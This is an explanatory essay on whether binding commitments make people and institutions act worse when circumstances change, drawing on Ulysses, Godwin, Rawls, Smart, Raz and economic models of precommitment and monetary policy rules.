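# Do binding commitments make agents act worse when circumstances change?

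## What is a binding commitment, and how could it make an agent act worse?

A binding commitment is anything an agent, such as a person, company or government, does now that makes a later course of action harder to abandon. A worker makes one by paying into an account that stays locked until retirement, and a company makes one by publishing a rule for its own conduct and staking its reputation on keeping it. A commitment made in order to restrict one's own later choices is a precommitment. The alternative to commitment is discretion, where the agent chooses at the time of action, unrestricted by any earlier commitment.

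Commitments make agents more reliable but limit their freedom to respond to what they learn later. William Godwin, an English philosopher of the 1790s, objected that promises draw attention away from the merits of an act, and economists have since built formal models of the trade-off. Here, an agent "acts worse" if it serves its own considered aims less well than it would have with discretion.

*Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of the social theorist Jon Elster's book on self-binding, starts from the ordinary case, in which people prefer more money to less and more possible occupations to fewer. It is therefore odd that anyone should want fewer options. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, puts the puzzle more sharply: a commitment looks redundant if the agent will prefer the committed act anyway, and irrational if the agent will not. She answers that some benefits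 of self-control and cooperation are out of reach without restraint. In her version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two bank robbers each serve two years if both stay silent and eleven if both give evidence. Each cuts a year from his own sentence by giving evidence, whatever the other does, so both would gain from a device that held them to silence.

People can also use commitments against an adversary. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls having the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, exclude such strategic uses from their definition of a commitment device, which covers only arrangements that help people carry out their own plans when they themselves are the likely cause of failure. They also exclude most advance purchases, because people usually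 make them for other reasons. A concert ticket makes it harder to stay at home, but few people buy one for that purpose, so in the terms used here it is a commitment but not a precommitment.

### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe has warned Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) that he must sail past the Sirens, whose song no sailor can resist. In the translation on Perseus, an online library, he tells his men to lash him to the mast and, if he begs for release, to "bind me more tightly still". Then he stops their ears with wax. When the song begins, he frowns to signal that he wants to be freed, and two of the crew add stronger bonds. Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and untie him.

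On Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent commits itself by acting now to remove some of its later options. Binding itself must also be easier than holding out unaided. The ropes committed Ulysses in this sense because they limited what he could do, while Circe's warning was only a prediction and left his options unchanged. Verbeek illustrates the difference by retelling the story with Ulysses as an office worker who must pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. If he will still prefer dinner when his friends call out to him, he doesn't need to decide anything beforehand. If he foresees that he will want the bar by then, Elster's advice is to take another street.

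An intention is harder to tell apart from a commitment. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that it is rational to resist reconsidering an intention, that is, reopening a question that a plan had settled. Verbeek, building on this, says that once Ulysses has decided to go home, he can still enter the bar, but doing so is no longer reasonable. The decision keeps this force until he gets new information. The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision removes the option altogether. Verbeek replies that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, which it plainly is not. A bare intention is therefore the weakest sort of commitment, while a binding commitment is backed by something that stays in place after the agent has changed its mind.

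A promise, unlike Ulysses's order to his crew to keep him at the mast, gives someone else a claim on what the promisor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over the promisor's actions. If you promise me a lift home, I can insist on it or let you off. Most promises are also commitments, since breaking them leaves the promisor worse off in some way. In *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi (2018) describes someone who has promised to pick up a friend and so can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even after coming to think that reading would be a better use of it.

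### What holds the agent

Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a spectrum from hard, where the penalty for deviating is so large that the agent effectively can't, to soft, where deviating causes only a little discomfort. The way an agent is bound also determines what it can do if the committed act turns out to be a bad idea.

| What holds the agent | Example | If the act has become a bad idea |
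|---|---|---|
| A removed option | Ulysses at the mast; a shopper who cuts up a credit card | The agent is stuck unless someone else can undo the arrangement |
| A penalty | A runner who will owe a friend $1,000 if she walks | The agent can pay and leave |
| Reputation | A vow to a spouse; a public pledge | The agent can leave, at a price that depends on whether onlookers can see the reason |
| Conscience | A savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" | The agent can leave whenever it accepts its own excuse |

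A penalty of the right size can deter an agent from abandoning a commitment for bad reasons while still letting it leave for good ones. The penalty has to outweigh any temptation to quit but be smaller than the harm of carrying out an outdated commitment. Most runners would keep going through ordinary tiredness to avoid losing $1,000, but few would run on a broken ankle. Such a penalty works as an escape clause, a provision that lets the agent set a commitment aside under stated conditions or by accepting a stated penalty. Physical restraints such as ropes don't let the agent leave by accepting a penalty. Reputational penalties are less predictable, because a distant observer may not be able to tell a justified departure from a lapse.

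### Changed desires and changed facts

Ulysses bound himself against a desire he could foresee. Schelling's 1982 lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, describes the general case, in which a person's preferences about an act change between the time it lies in the future and the time of acting. His examples range from scratching to attempted suicide. When the change is predictable, economists call it time inconsistency. Schelling (1980) gives an example from his own boyhood. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He woke cold in the night, cursed his earlier self for removing the blanket and swore to put it back the next night. But at the next bedtime, when he was warm, he left it off again, although he had learned nothing new and knew the night would be cold.

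In a storm, the same ropes could do harm. Homer's sea is calm at the Sirens' island, but suppose a squall builds ahead of the ship. The rowers sit with their backs to it. Ulysses, tied halfway up the mast, sees it coming and shouts to them to free him so that he can take charge. They cannot hear him. They see a man straining at his ropes, which is just what he told them to expect, and they pull the knots tighter. Something close to this happens in the next lines of the *Odyssey*. Soon after the crew have untied Ulysses, a great wave and the roar of the sea frighten them into dropping their oars, and he walks the deck and rallies them. Had the wave come a little sooner, he would still have been tied to the mast, and the crew could not have heard him.

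One way to separate the cases is to ask what Ulysses would have wanted before he set out. He planned for his own begging and still wanted the ropes, but he would have wanted his men to release him in a squall. A change of circumstances, such as the squall, consists of new or newly learned facts that bear on whether the committed act is still a good one, so a change of desire alone does not count.

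Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates are to know which Ulysses to trust. The wax makes this harder than the ropes do. Elster notes in the preface to his own book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that Ulysses bound himself but also put wax in the rowers' ears. The wax keeps the crew from questioning him or hearing a good reason to change the plan. The rowers needed the wax because the song would have caught them too. An agreed hand signal for "storm" would not have been safe either, because an enchanted Ulysses would have used it. The Sirens even present their lure as information, promising that whoever listens will leave wiser and that they can tell him everything that is going to happen.

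Some changes of desire are also worth taking seriously. Verbeek imagines Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark can foresee that his desires will change, but he would be foolish to bind himself against this, because what is good for him will change too. Unlike Ulysses, he has no reason to distrust his later judgement.

With the runner, whom Bryan and colleagues call Rachel, desire and fact are tangled together. She is about to set off on a ten-mile training run and signs the $1,000 contract. Write B for the true benefit of running and C for its true cost. Before the run she believes that the benefit is larger (B₀ > C₀). Out on the road she believes the opposite (B₁ < C₁), so without the contract she would walk. The contract leaves her better off only if two conditions hold:

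- B₁ + 1,000 > C₁, so that the threatened loss is enough to keep her running;
- B > C, so that running really is worth it.

If the penalty is too small, Rachel walks and loses the money as well. If running isn't worth it, the contract works as she designed it but makes her run when she should have walked. Bryan and colleagues note that economists rarely discuss this possibility, although Rachel probably knows more about how hard running is when she is on the road, and the memory of pain fades. One school of economists treats both of her choices as correct in their circumstances and counts the contract as an improvement because it came first, but this simply assumes that the earlier choice should take priority. Whether her aching legs are a temptation or evidence that she should walk depends on whether she was better informed when she made the contract or when she was on the road, and we can't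 tell which from her choices alone.

### Three costs

The most obvious disadvantage is that the agent cannot respond to new information. Ulysses sees the squall and understands it, and his judgement is as good as ever, but the commitment stops him from acting on it.

An agent may also stop considering the merits of what it has committed to do. A rower ordered to ignore Ulysses and keep the stroke could still turn his head and check the sky, but he has little reason to, because he already has his instructions. Godwin worried about this danger. It is hard to separate from one of the main benefits of planning, which is that it helps people who lack the time and attention to weigh everything afresh. Verbeek describes the attitude of someone with a settled plan as "problem solved—no need to think about it any more", and allows for reconsideration when new information turns up, but someone who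 has stopped looking may not notice the new information.

The remaining way a binding commitment can make an agent act worse is by giving it a reason to distort its judgement of the facts. This happens with contingent commitments, which specify in advance what the agent must do in which circumstances. Suppose Ulysses had sworn to turn back if he saw a storm ahead. Somebody must then decide whether the dark patch on the horizon is a storm, and a crew longing for home has a motive to call it haze. Without the oath, they could admit it was a storm and sail on anyway, but under the oath they can sail on only by denying it. The crew may therefore misreport the weather as well as sail into danger.

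No single fix solves all of these problems. An escape clause helps an agent that notices a change in circumstances but cannot act on it. It doesn't help an agent that has stopped checking for changes, and it gives an agent that distorts its judgement more conditions to argue about.

### One bad act and the whole policy

Judging a commitment fairly means comparing everything that follows from having it with everything that would follow from the alternative. If the squall sinks the ship with Ulysses still tied to the mast, he may still have been right to have himself tied there. He was choosing for the whole passage, based on what he knew, and the alternative was to meet the Sirens unbound.

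For example, an agent might face 100 occasions on which it is either bound by a commitment or free to choose. Without the commitment, it lapses on 30 of them and loses 10 points each time, so the commitment prevents a loss of 300 points. On 10 other occasions, circumstances have changed and the commitment forces an outdated act that loses 20 points, or 200 in all. The commitment makes no difference on the remaining 60.

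| Outdated acts in 100 occasions | Saved by preventing 30 lapses | Lost through outdated acts | Net result of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 200 | gain of 100 |
| 15 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | loss of 100 |

The commitment in the top row is good, but it still produces ten visible mistakes, while the 30 lapses it prevents are invisible because they never happen. Anyone who counts only the mistakes will therefore condemn good commitments along with bad ones. It is also wrong to defend a commitment only by the temptation it guards against, because the one in the bottom row prevents just as many lapses and does harm overall.

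Philosophers disagree about how far a good policy can justify a bad act done under it. Bratman defends a limited "two-tier" view, which judges habits of reconsideration by their results and then judges particular cases by those habits. He limits it to avoid a version of what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. Andreou suspects that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating is exaggerated. On her account, the two kinds of judgment agree if one evaluates both acts and deliberation as wholes, or both as they unfold through time.

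The count also depends on the alternative to binding. The loss from binding is 200 only if a free agent would have found the better act on all ten occasions when circumstances had changed. If it would have missed some, the loss is smaller. Another alternative is a commitment with an escape clause. Suppose the clause spares the agent eight of the ten outdated acts but lets ten of the 30 lapses back in. The agent then gains 200 from the 20 lapses still prevented and loses 40 from the two remaining outdated acts. The net gain is 160, which is more than the strict commitment yields. If the clause lets 20 lapses back in, the net gain falls to 60 and the strict commitment is better.

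A rare disaster can outweigh the gain. If nine of the ten outdated acts in the top row still cause a loss of 20 each, but the tenth causes a loss of 220 because of a severe storm, the overall gain of 100 becomes a loss of 100.

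## Do promises draw attention away from the merits of an act?

William Godwin's *Political Justice* (1793) is the founding work of philosophical anarchism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000). Its central principle, private judgement, is that each person should act on their own understanding of what justice requires. Godwin objected to government, marriage and even orchestras because people in them have to defer to someone else. He also disliked people deferring to their own earlier selves, as they do when they keep a promise.

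Godwin discusses promises in Book III, chapter III, while attacking the social contract, the theory that people must obey their government because they have promised to. He replies that promises are not the foundation of morality. If people should keep them, it is because doing so "tends to the welfare of intelligent beings", and the same reason supports every other duty directly. He then argues that promises are bad in themselves. The fullest version of his argument is in the revised chapter, Anarchy Archives' *Of Promises*.

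### Godwin's three arguments

Godwin believes that justice requires people to do whatever benefits everyone most. He uses this to construct a dilemma:

1. Every act does some good or harm, however slight, so no act is morally indifferent. Justice already determines the best use of each person's money, time and abilities.
2. If the promised act was already a duty, the promise only adds another motive for doing it, and an inferior one.
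3. If the act was not already a duty, the promise competes with whatever was.
4. A promise is therefore either superfluous or harmful.

Suppose a donor has promised £10 to a hospital. If the hospital is the best place for the money, she should give it whether or not she promised. Godwin thinks the promise still does some harm, because virtue depends partly on motive and she is learning to give because she said she would, rather than because patients need help. If the £10 would do more good elsewhere, the promise pulls her away from the better act. Godwin also rejects the defence that promises can at least settle choices where nothing is at stake. He argues that such choices only look indifferent because we haven't traced their consequences.

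He next argues that a promise prevents people from using what they learn between making it and keeping it. Good choices need information, which takes time to gather. Someone who decides today what to do in two months gives up two months of learning, which Godwin compares to living on money one hasn't yet earned. His example is an indentured servant, who contracts to live with and work for a master for a fixed number of years. The master agrees to keep the servant and treat him the same way throughout, whatever his character turns out to be, and the servant agrees to stay, however cruel or absurd the master proves. Each will soon know far more about the other than when they signed, but the contract prevents them from acting on it.

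Godwin argues in a single sentence that promises, so far as they have any effect, "call off our attention from the direct tendencies of our conduct" and fix it on the mere fact of having promised. On this view, a man who has promised to lend his cart on Friday attends to the date when he should consider who needs the cart most.

The sentence combines the psychological claim that people who have made a promise notice less about the effects of their actions with the moral claim that they give the promise more weight than it deserves. Either could be true without the other. The owner of the cart may see that a neighbour needs it more and still lend it to the man he promised. He has noticed the need, but might be wrong to keep his promise. Or he may think that promises have no special weight, but never hear of his neighbour's trouble because he considered the matter closed. Arguments about why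 promises bind can address the moral claim, but testing the psychological claim requires observing how people behave.

### What Godwin changed and what he conceded

The first version of Godwin's chapter, published in *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice* (1793), includes neither the servant nor the remark about attention. Godwin relied mainly on the dilemma and drew a severe conclusion from it. A man promises money to a good cause, and before he pays, a nobler cause appears. Godwin says he should support the nobler one, because a promise "can make no alteration in the case". He adds that anyone who was counting on the money was expecting the man to do wrong, and that the disappointment will teach people to rely more on their own efforts. Godwin only hints at the argument from information, when he says that a promise would be innocent enough if people took it as a statement of present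 intention that left the speaker free to learn more.

Godwin revised the book extensively for a second edition in November 1795 and again for a third in December 1797, according to the Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Political Justice*. The later chapter contains more arguments against promises, but also more concessions. Godwin wrote in 1800 that he had at first neglected the principle that morality rests only on pleasure and pain. He applies that principle to promises by comparing them to amputation. Losing a leg is painful and leaves a man worse off for life, even when it saves him from gangrene. Godwin holds that a promise can likewise be necessary and still be an evil.

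He accepts that some promises are unavoidable. He calls a promise "perfect" if the speaker declares an intention in order to give someone else grounds for relying on it. A promise is "imperfect" if the other person relies on the declaration even though the speaker did not make it for that purpose. Nobody can avoid imperfect promises, because people can't always keep quiet about their plans, and candour often requires them to answer when asked. Some perfect promises are useful as well. Two people who want to meet tomorrow should name a time and place, so that neither wastes the day.

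Godwin also admits that promises can create serious obligations. Suppose a buyer promises £500 for a book that will take its author several months to produce. Once the author has done the work, the buyer can rarely justify saying he has found a better use for the money. Godwin compares a buyer who refuses to pay to an employer who refuses to pay a labourer at the end of the day. If the buyer has advanced £300 and the author cannot repay it, the author must finish the book. Godwin's reason is that everyone is entitled to a sphere of discretion in which others should not interfere, and that misleading someone into months of work interferes with it as much as force would.

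These obligations have limits. Godwin thinks a starving man may take food from his neighbour's store, and that a debt is usually a weaker claim than ownership. Every promise therefore carries an unspoken exception for "unforeseen and imperious circumstances", an idea with older parallels in law and philosophy. He also distinguishes a promise the speaker never meant to keep, which almost always disgraces him, from one he breaks because of something he has learned since. For example, a writer who has promised not to criticise the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, may later find that this seriously limits the good he can do. Godwin says he ought to break the promise, unless that would greatly encroach on someone else's sphere.

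The implied reserve weakens the argument from information, because a promise that allows for grave surprises lets its maker act on some of what he learns later. The reserve does not help a servant who merely finds that the place doesn't suit him. But Godwin counts only what the parties lose by being unable to act on later knowledge, and leaves out what they gain by knowing how the other will act. A master who can count on a servant staying for seven years has reason to teach him a trade. The argument also assumes that later judgement is better, which was not true of Ulysses when he heard the Sirens.

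### When other people rely on a promise

The dilemma compares the promised act with what would have been right without the promise, so it leaves out what the promise changed. In another of Godwin's examples from 1793, he arranges to meet a ship's captain at the Royal Exchange. Before they arrange this, the captain doesn't care whether Godwin goes there. Afterwards, the captain puts off other business to be there, and Godwin would waste the captain's day by staying at home. Going to the Exchange was not a duty before the promise, and it does not conflict with duty now. The promise has made it the better act, so neither branch of the dilemma fits.

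Godwin anticipated this objection. He replied that the captain's expectation is what matters, and that he would have just as strong a reason to go if someone else had told him the captain would be waiting. Several modern theories also explain promises through expectations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, T. M. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to give people an assurance they want and then let them down. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and thinks breaking it is wrong only if the other person suffers some loss.

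Critics say that such theories are circular. The captain needs a reason to expect Godwin before his expectation can oblige Godwin to come. If his reason is that Godwin has promised and is therefore obliged to come, the obligation must exist before the expectation that is supposed to create it. Godwin can avoid this circularity since, in his view, people rely on one another because they understand human motives. This understanding may be enough for an appointment, but it is less likely to be enough for a book.

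Suppose writing the book costs the author £300 in lost earnings, and the buyer will pay £500 on delivery. The author should start only if the chance of being paid is above 60%, since £300 is 60% of £500. Now suppose the buyer will pay only if no better use for the money has turned up by then, and the chance of that is 50%. The author can expect £250 for £300 worth of work, and so declines. The buyer gets no book, although he wanted it and honestly meant to pay. A more benevolent buyer might be even less reliable, because once the book is finished, the £500 could well do more good for a hungry family than for the author. Godwin avoids this result by saying that the buyer can rarely back out. But a buyer who accepts this no longer asks, when payment is due, where the money would do most good.

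### The value of the practice

The philosopher David Hume had explained about fifty years earlier why people would accept such a restriction. He found it mysterious that anyone could create a duty just by saying so, and compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. He explained promising as a human convention. Everyone can see that they benefit when people keep their word, and in time they also come to feel that keeping promises is morally right. Godwin cites Hume for the claim that promises get their authority from the general welfare. But this leaves open whether people who make promises should consider the general welfare again when the time comes to keep them.

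Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argues that promisors should not decide whether to keep a promise by weighing the merits of the promised act. He distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A legislator may ask whether punishing theft benefits society, but a judge asks only whether the accused stole. Baseball's rule-makers might ask whether allowing a fourth strike would improve the game, but a batter with three strikes cannot demand a fourth because it would.

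A utilitarian, who judges things by their effect on overall happiness, can therefore defend the practice of promising without letting people break promises whenever that would be best overall. Rawls argues that the point of promising is to "abdicate one's title" to act on such considerations, so that people can make plans together. Promisors may still ask whether they have an accepted excuse, which can include extremely severe consequences of keeping the promise or a change in the circumstances that the practice takes for granted. But if a child's only defense for breaking her promise was that it was best on the whole, adults would correct her, because she would not yet have learned what a promise is.

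Rawls answers the moral claim directly. He accepts that people who make promises set aside some of the merits of an act, and he explains why that is useful. The author can start the book because the buyer has given up his free choice. The excuses Rawls allows for breaking a promise are close to Godwin's implied reserve, so the two mainly disagree about ordinary cases, where breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it.

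### Rule worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, replies on Godwin's side. He argues that a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases is a good guide for anyone who is short of time or likely to be biased. Smart thinks, for example, that a man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. But he calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow the rule even after working out the consequences impartially and knowing that this case is one of the 1%. He compares this to a navigator who correctly calculates his ship's position but instead trusts a conflicting almanac that is wrong 1% of the time.

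The answer depends largely on whether people can tell when they are facing an exception. Suppose someone makes 100 promises, of which 99 are best kept and one is best broken. If he keeps them all, he makes one mistake. If he weighs each case and judges correctly 95% of the time, he will wrongly break about five of the 99. He will probably also spot the exception, but each time he decides to break a promise, there is about an 84% chance that he is wrong. Weighing each case is better only if the exception matters more than about five times as much as each of the other promises. This gives utilitarians a reason to excuse breaking a promise to prevent a disaster, but not to achieve a small improvement.

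Smart could accept this arithmetic, since he says that a navigator who is likely to make mistakes should trust the almanac. He asks why people should still keep the rule once they have allowed for their own errors. The best answer is that the other party needed to know in advance that the promisor would not reconsider. That is true of the author and her book, but not of every promise.

### A secret promise to a dying friend

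Philosophers test these positions on promises that nobody else knows about. In Smart's version, a man on a desert island promises his dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart thinks he ought to give it to the hospital. The friend is dead, and since nobody will find out, nobody will lose faith in promises. Smart admits that he would probably keep such a promise out of habit. He also thinks that if the public did find out, it would be rational to condemn the survivor, because condemning people who break promises is useful even when a particular breach is right.

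The case is difficult for theories based on expectation or reliance, because the dead friend can no longer be disappointed. The philosopher W. D. Ross used a similar example against utilitarians who say that every broken promise damages the practice of promising. A secret breach does no such damage, but the promise still seems as binding. Rawls imagines a son who made a promise to his dying father about an estate, and he agrees with Ross that damage to the practice cannot explain why the promise binds. In Rawls's view, the son must keep his promise because he made it, and finding a better use for the money is not an excuse under the rules of the practice.

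The best reason to deny the son that excuse is that a dying man wants to know that someone will carry out his wishes. If everybody knew that survivors redirect the money whenever they find a better cause, no promise could reassure him. A survivor who already agrees with Smart can comfort his friend only by hiding what he believes. This does not settle the matter, because a survivor may promise sincerely and change his mind later, and Godwin judges that much less harshly than a false promise.

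Godwin's 1793 reasoning implies that the hospital should get the money. His later chapter is less clear, because it says that people should not take over someone else's property just to put it to better use, and the fortune belonged to the friend. Either way, the survivor has compared the jockey club with the hospital and knows which would do more good, so the case tests only the moral claim.

### Reasons that a promise excludes

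The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers another explanation of why a promisor should not simply do what seems best at the time. If a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, Raz holds that the promise gives her both a reason to go and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as a wish to stay at home and read. He calls the two together a protected reason. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that a protected reason can still give way. For example, if an elderly relative urgently needs help, the woman may be right to miss lunch, even if she has no obligation to help.

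Godwin treats a promise as one more reason to weigh, and thinks it is either unnecessary or misleading. Raz thinks a promise also excludes some other reasons from consideration. If Raz is right, a promisor who ignores her own convenience is not giving the promise too much weight, because she promised partly to keep her convenience from determining what she does.

*The* *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* 

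essay opposes this picture. It argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation, because people should always do what the balance of reasons favours. A defender of Godwin could add that the friend's expectation and the annoyance of eating alone can go on the scales with everything else. That works for a lunch. It works less well for the book, where the author needs to know beforehand that the buyer will not weigh everything again.

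Raz holds that promises are binding because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, replies that a power can be desirable without existing. It might be better if a faculty committee, rather than the dean, could suspend students, but that does not give the committee the power to do so. A legislature could create such a power by passing a rule, but morality has no legislature. Murphy prefers Hume's view that promises depend on a social practice, though he acknowledges that it conflicts with the common-sense idea that a promisor owes performance to the promisee, not to society at large.

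Raz (2012), in *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, describes promissory reasons as content-independent, meaning that they do not depend on what was promised, and says that this makes them hard to explain. Lin, in *Promising to Do Wrong*, raises a puzzle that recalls Godwin's donor. If promises create reasons, someone with two obligations might promise to fulfil the less important one and then claim that she need do nothing more. But nobody can escape a duty to drive an injured stranger to hospital by promising to water a neighbour's plants. A promise can plausibly exclude the promisor's convenience or a slightly better offer from consideration, but not urgent claims that other people already have on her. Godwin's moral claim is right about people who use promises to avoid such duties, but much weaker against people who keep a promise to their own disadvantage.

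None of these replies shows that promisors keep noticing what matters. Raz's exclusionary reasons concern what people act on, and a person can notice a fact without acting on it. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife to base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Colin may know what each school costs, as long as he does not choose one because it is cheap. But he now has less reason to find out the fees. The excuses Rawls allows and Godwin's implied reserve are also useful only to promisors who notice that circumstances have changed.

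A promise can also draw attention to the merits of an act. Colin will probably look more closely at what his son needs, and someone who has promised to visit a sick friend may think about that friend more. Godwin gives no evidence that promises usually reduce this attention more than they increase it. Psychologists have since begun to study the question in experiments.

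## When is binding oneself worth the lost freedom to adapt?

People who bind themselves do lose the benefit of later learning, as Godwin complained, but they may still have good reason to do it. They may distrust their own later desires, or need someone else to believe a threat or an assurance. Or others may already be acting on expectations about their behavior.

### Self-control

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible spending plan today will still want to follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. Usually they won't, because of the way people discount the future, or give less weight to more distant pleasures.

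Suppose a woman always gives full weight to pleasures in the current year, 0.6 to those a year away and 0.5 to those two years away. In 1957 she can have a treat worth 10, or she can save the money for one worth 14 in 1958. In 1956 she values the earlier treat at 6 and the later one at 7, so she plans to save. In 1957 she values them at 10 and 8.4, so she spends the money, although she has learned nothing new. This is time inconsistency, as with Schelling's blanket. Strotz showed that people avoid it only if each extra year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, as in 1, 0.8, 0.64. She would then rank the two treats the same way in both years.

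Someone who knows she will abandon her plans can either precommit or settle for the best plan she will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include Christmas clubs, which pay savers little interest but keep their money out of reach until December. He also took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

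This leaves open which of the two selves should decide. Strotz doubted there was a general answer, but he was willing to trust people's decisions about periods that begin a couple of years ahead. No pleasure is close enough at that distance to distort the comparison, which is a reason to treat the earlier plan as the considered one.

Strotz's formal model leaves out risk, and he thinks a person with inconsistent preferences would always rather precommit if the future were certain. He therefore wonders why people don't precommit more often. He explains that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

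### Threats and assurances

Schelling studied how commitments affect other people's beliefs. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to get it for $16,000. If he just says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he has made an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet, and who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, will accept his offer.

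Commitments can make assurances believable in the same way. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. The victim might do better to confess to a disgraceful act, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim went to the police.

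The buyer's bet works because he cannot easily get out of it, but that also makes it risky. If the seller won't accept less than $17,000, the sale falls through, although without the bet the buyer could have paid that price and gained $3,000.

### Policies that other people anticipate

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that a government may need to bind itself even if its desires never change and it has no opponent. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, they call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given everything that has already happened and given that the government will choose in the same way later. They proved that a consistent policy is generally not the best one available.

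One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. Suppose that living there is worth $10 million more to a group of households than living elsewhere. Floods would do $40 million of damage, and dams to prevent it would cost taxpayers $15 million. The best outcome is an empty plain, because the dams would cost more than the households gain by living there. But once the houses are there, a government that cares about everyone's welfare will spend $15 million to prevent $40 million of damage. The households foresee this, so they build. They would stay away if they believed the government would never build dams, but the government cannot convince them just by saying so. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a law against building houses on the plain.

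Patents raise a similar problem. After someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if every manufacturer could copy it. But if inventors expect the government to allow copying, fewer of them will do the research.

Earlier arguments for rules, such as Milton Friedman's, relied on how little governments know about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a government that knows these effects, shares society's goals and takes the whole future into account at every step. The problem arises because people have already acted on their expectations by the time the government chooses, so it has no reason to consider how its choice affected those expectations. According to the Nobel Prize (2004) background paper on Kydland and Prescott's work, the problem affects many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy.

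The flood plain complicates the distinction between changed desires and changed facts. The houses are a new fact, and building dams is a sensible response to them. But the households built there because they expected the dams. A rule against building on the plain therefore does some good by not adapting to a change that the lack of a rule would have caused. The rule does harm when facts change for other reasons. If engineers invent a flood defence that costs only $6 million, building on the plain becomes worthwhile, and the rule blocks a gain of $4 million.

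### A model of the trade-off

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) applied this reasoning to inflation. A central bank can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expected when they set wages and prices. But people who understand this temptation will expect higher inflation from the start, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra output.

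A model in the same style can include a shock that nobody foresees, which gives the bank a good reason to want discretion. Events happen in this order:

1. Workers and firms form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and agree wages.
2. A shock, ε, raises or lowers output. It averages zero, and its variance, σ², measures how large shocks tend to be.
3. The central bank sees the shock and chooses inflation, π.

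Output, y, is measured from its normal level, so that y = π − πᵉ + ε. It rises when inflation is higher than people expected and when the shock is favourable. The bank wants to minimise the loss

π² + λ(y − k)².

The first term is the harm done by inflation or falling prices. The second is the harm done when output misses the bank's target, which is k above the normal level. Squaring makes large misses much worse than small ones, and λ is the weight the bank gives to output compared with inflation. The bank is tempted to surprise people because of k. Taxes and other distortions can hold normal output below the level that would be best for everyone, so even a bank with good motives can be tempted.

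**Fixed rule.** The bank commits to zero inflation whatever happens. People expect zero, so output simply equals the shock and the loss is λ(ε − k)². Because the shock averages zero, the expected loss is

λ(σ² + k²).

**Discretion.** The bank takes people's expectations as given and chooses the inflation rate with the smallest loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ). People can work this out too. Their expectation is correct on average only if πᵉ = λk, so inflation is λk − λε/(1 + λ) and output is ε/(1 + λ). The bank offsets part of each shock, but average output stays at its normal level and average inflation is λk. Putting these values into the loss gives an expected loss of

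λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

**Contingent commitment.** The bank commits in advance to a formula, π = −λε/(1 + λ). It responds to shocks exactly as it would under discretion, but it leaves out the λk of extra inflation. People expect zero inflation on average, and the expected loss is

λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

The contingent commitment is the best of the three whenever there are both shocks and a temptation. The loss under the fixed rule is λ²σ²/(1 + λ) higher than under the contingent commitment because the bank cannot respond to shocks, while the loss under discretion is λ²k² higher because people anticipate the temptation. The fixed rule therefore beats discretion only if the variance of the shocks, σ², is less than (1 + λ)k². If λ and k both equal 1, the variance must be below 2.

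| Variance of shocks (σ²) | Fixed rule | Discretion | Contingent commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The temptation is the same in every row, so the bank cannot decide whether to bind itself from the strength of the temptation alone. When the variance rises from 1 to 4, the fixed rule goes from better than discretion to worse, although discretion is no less prone to inflation. A larger λ favors the fixed rule. A bank that cares more about output has more to gain from responding to shocks, but it also creates more inflation under discretion, and the second effect is stronger.

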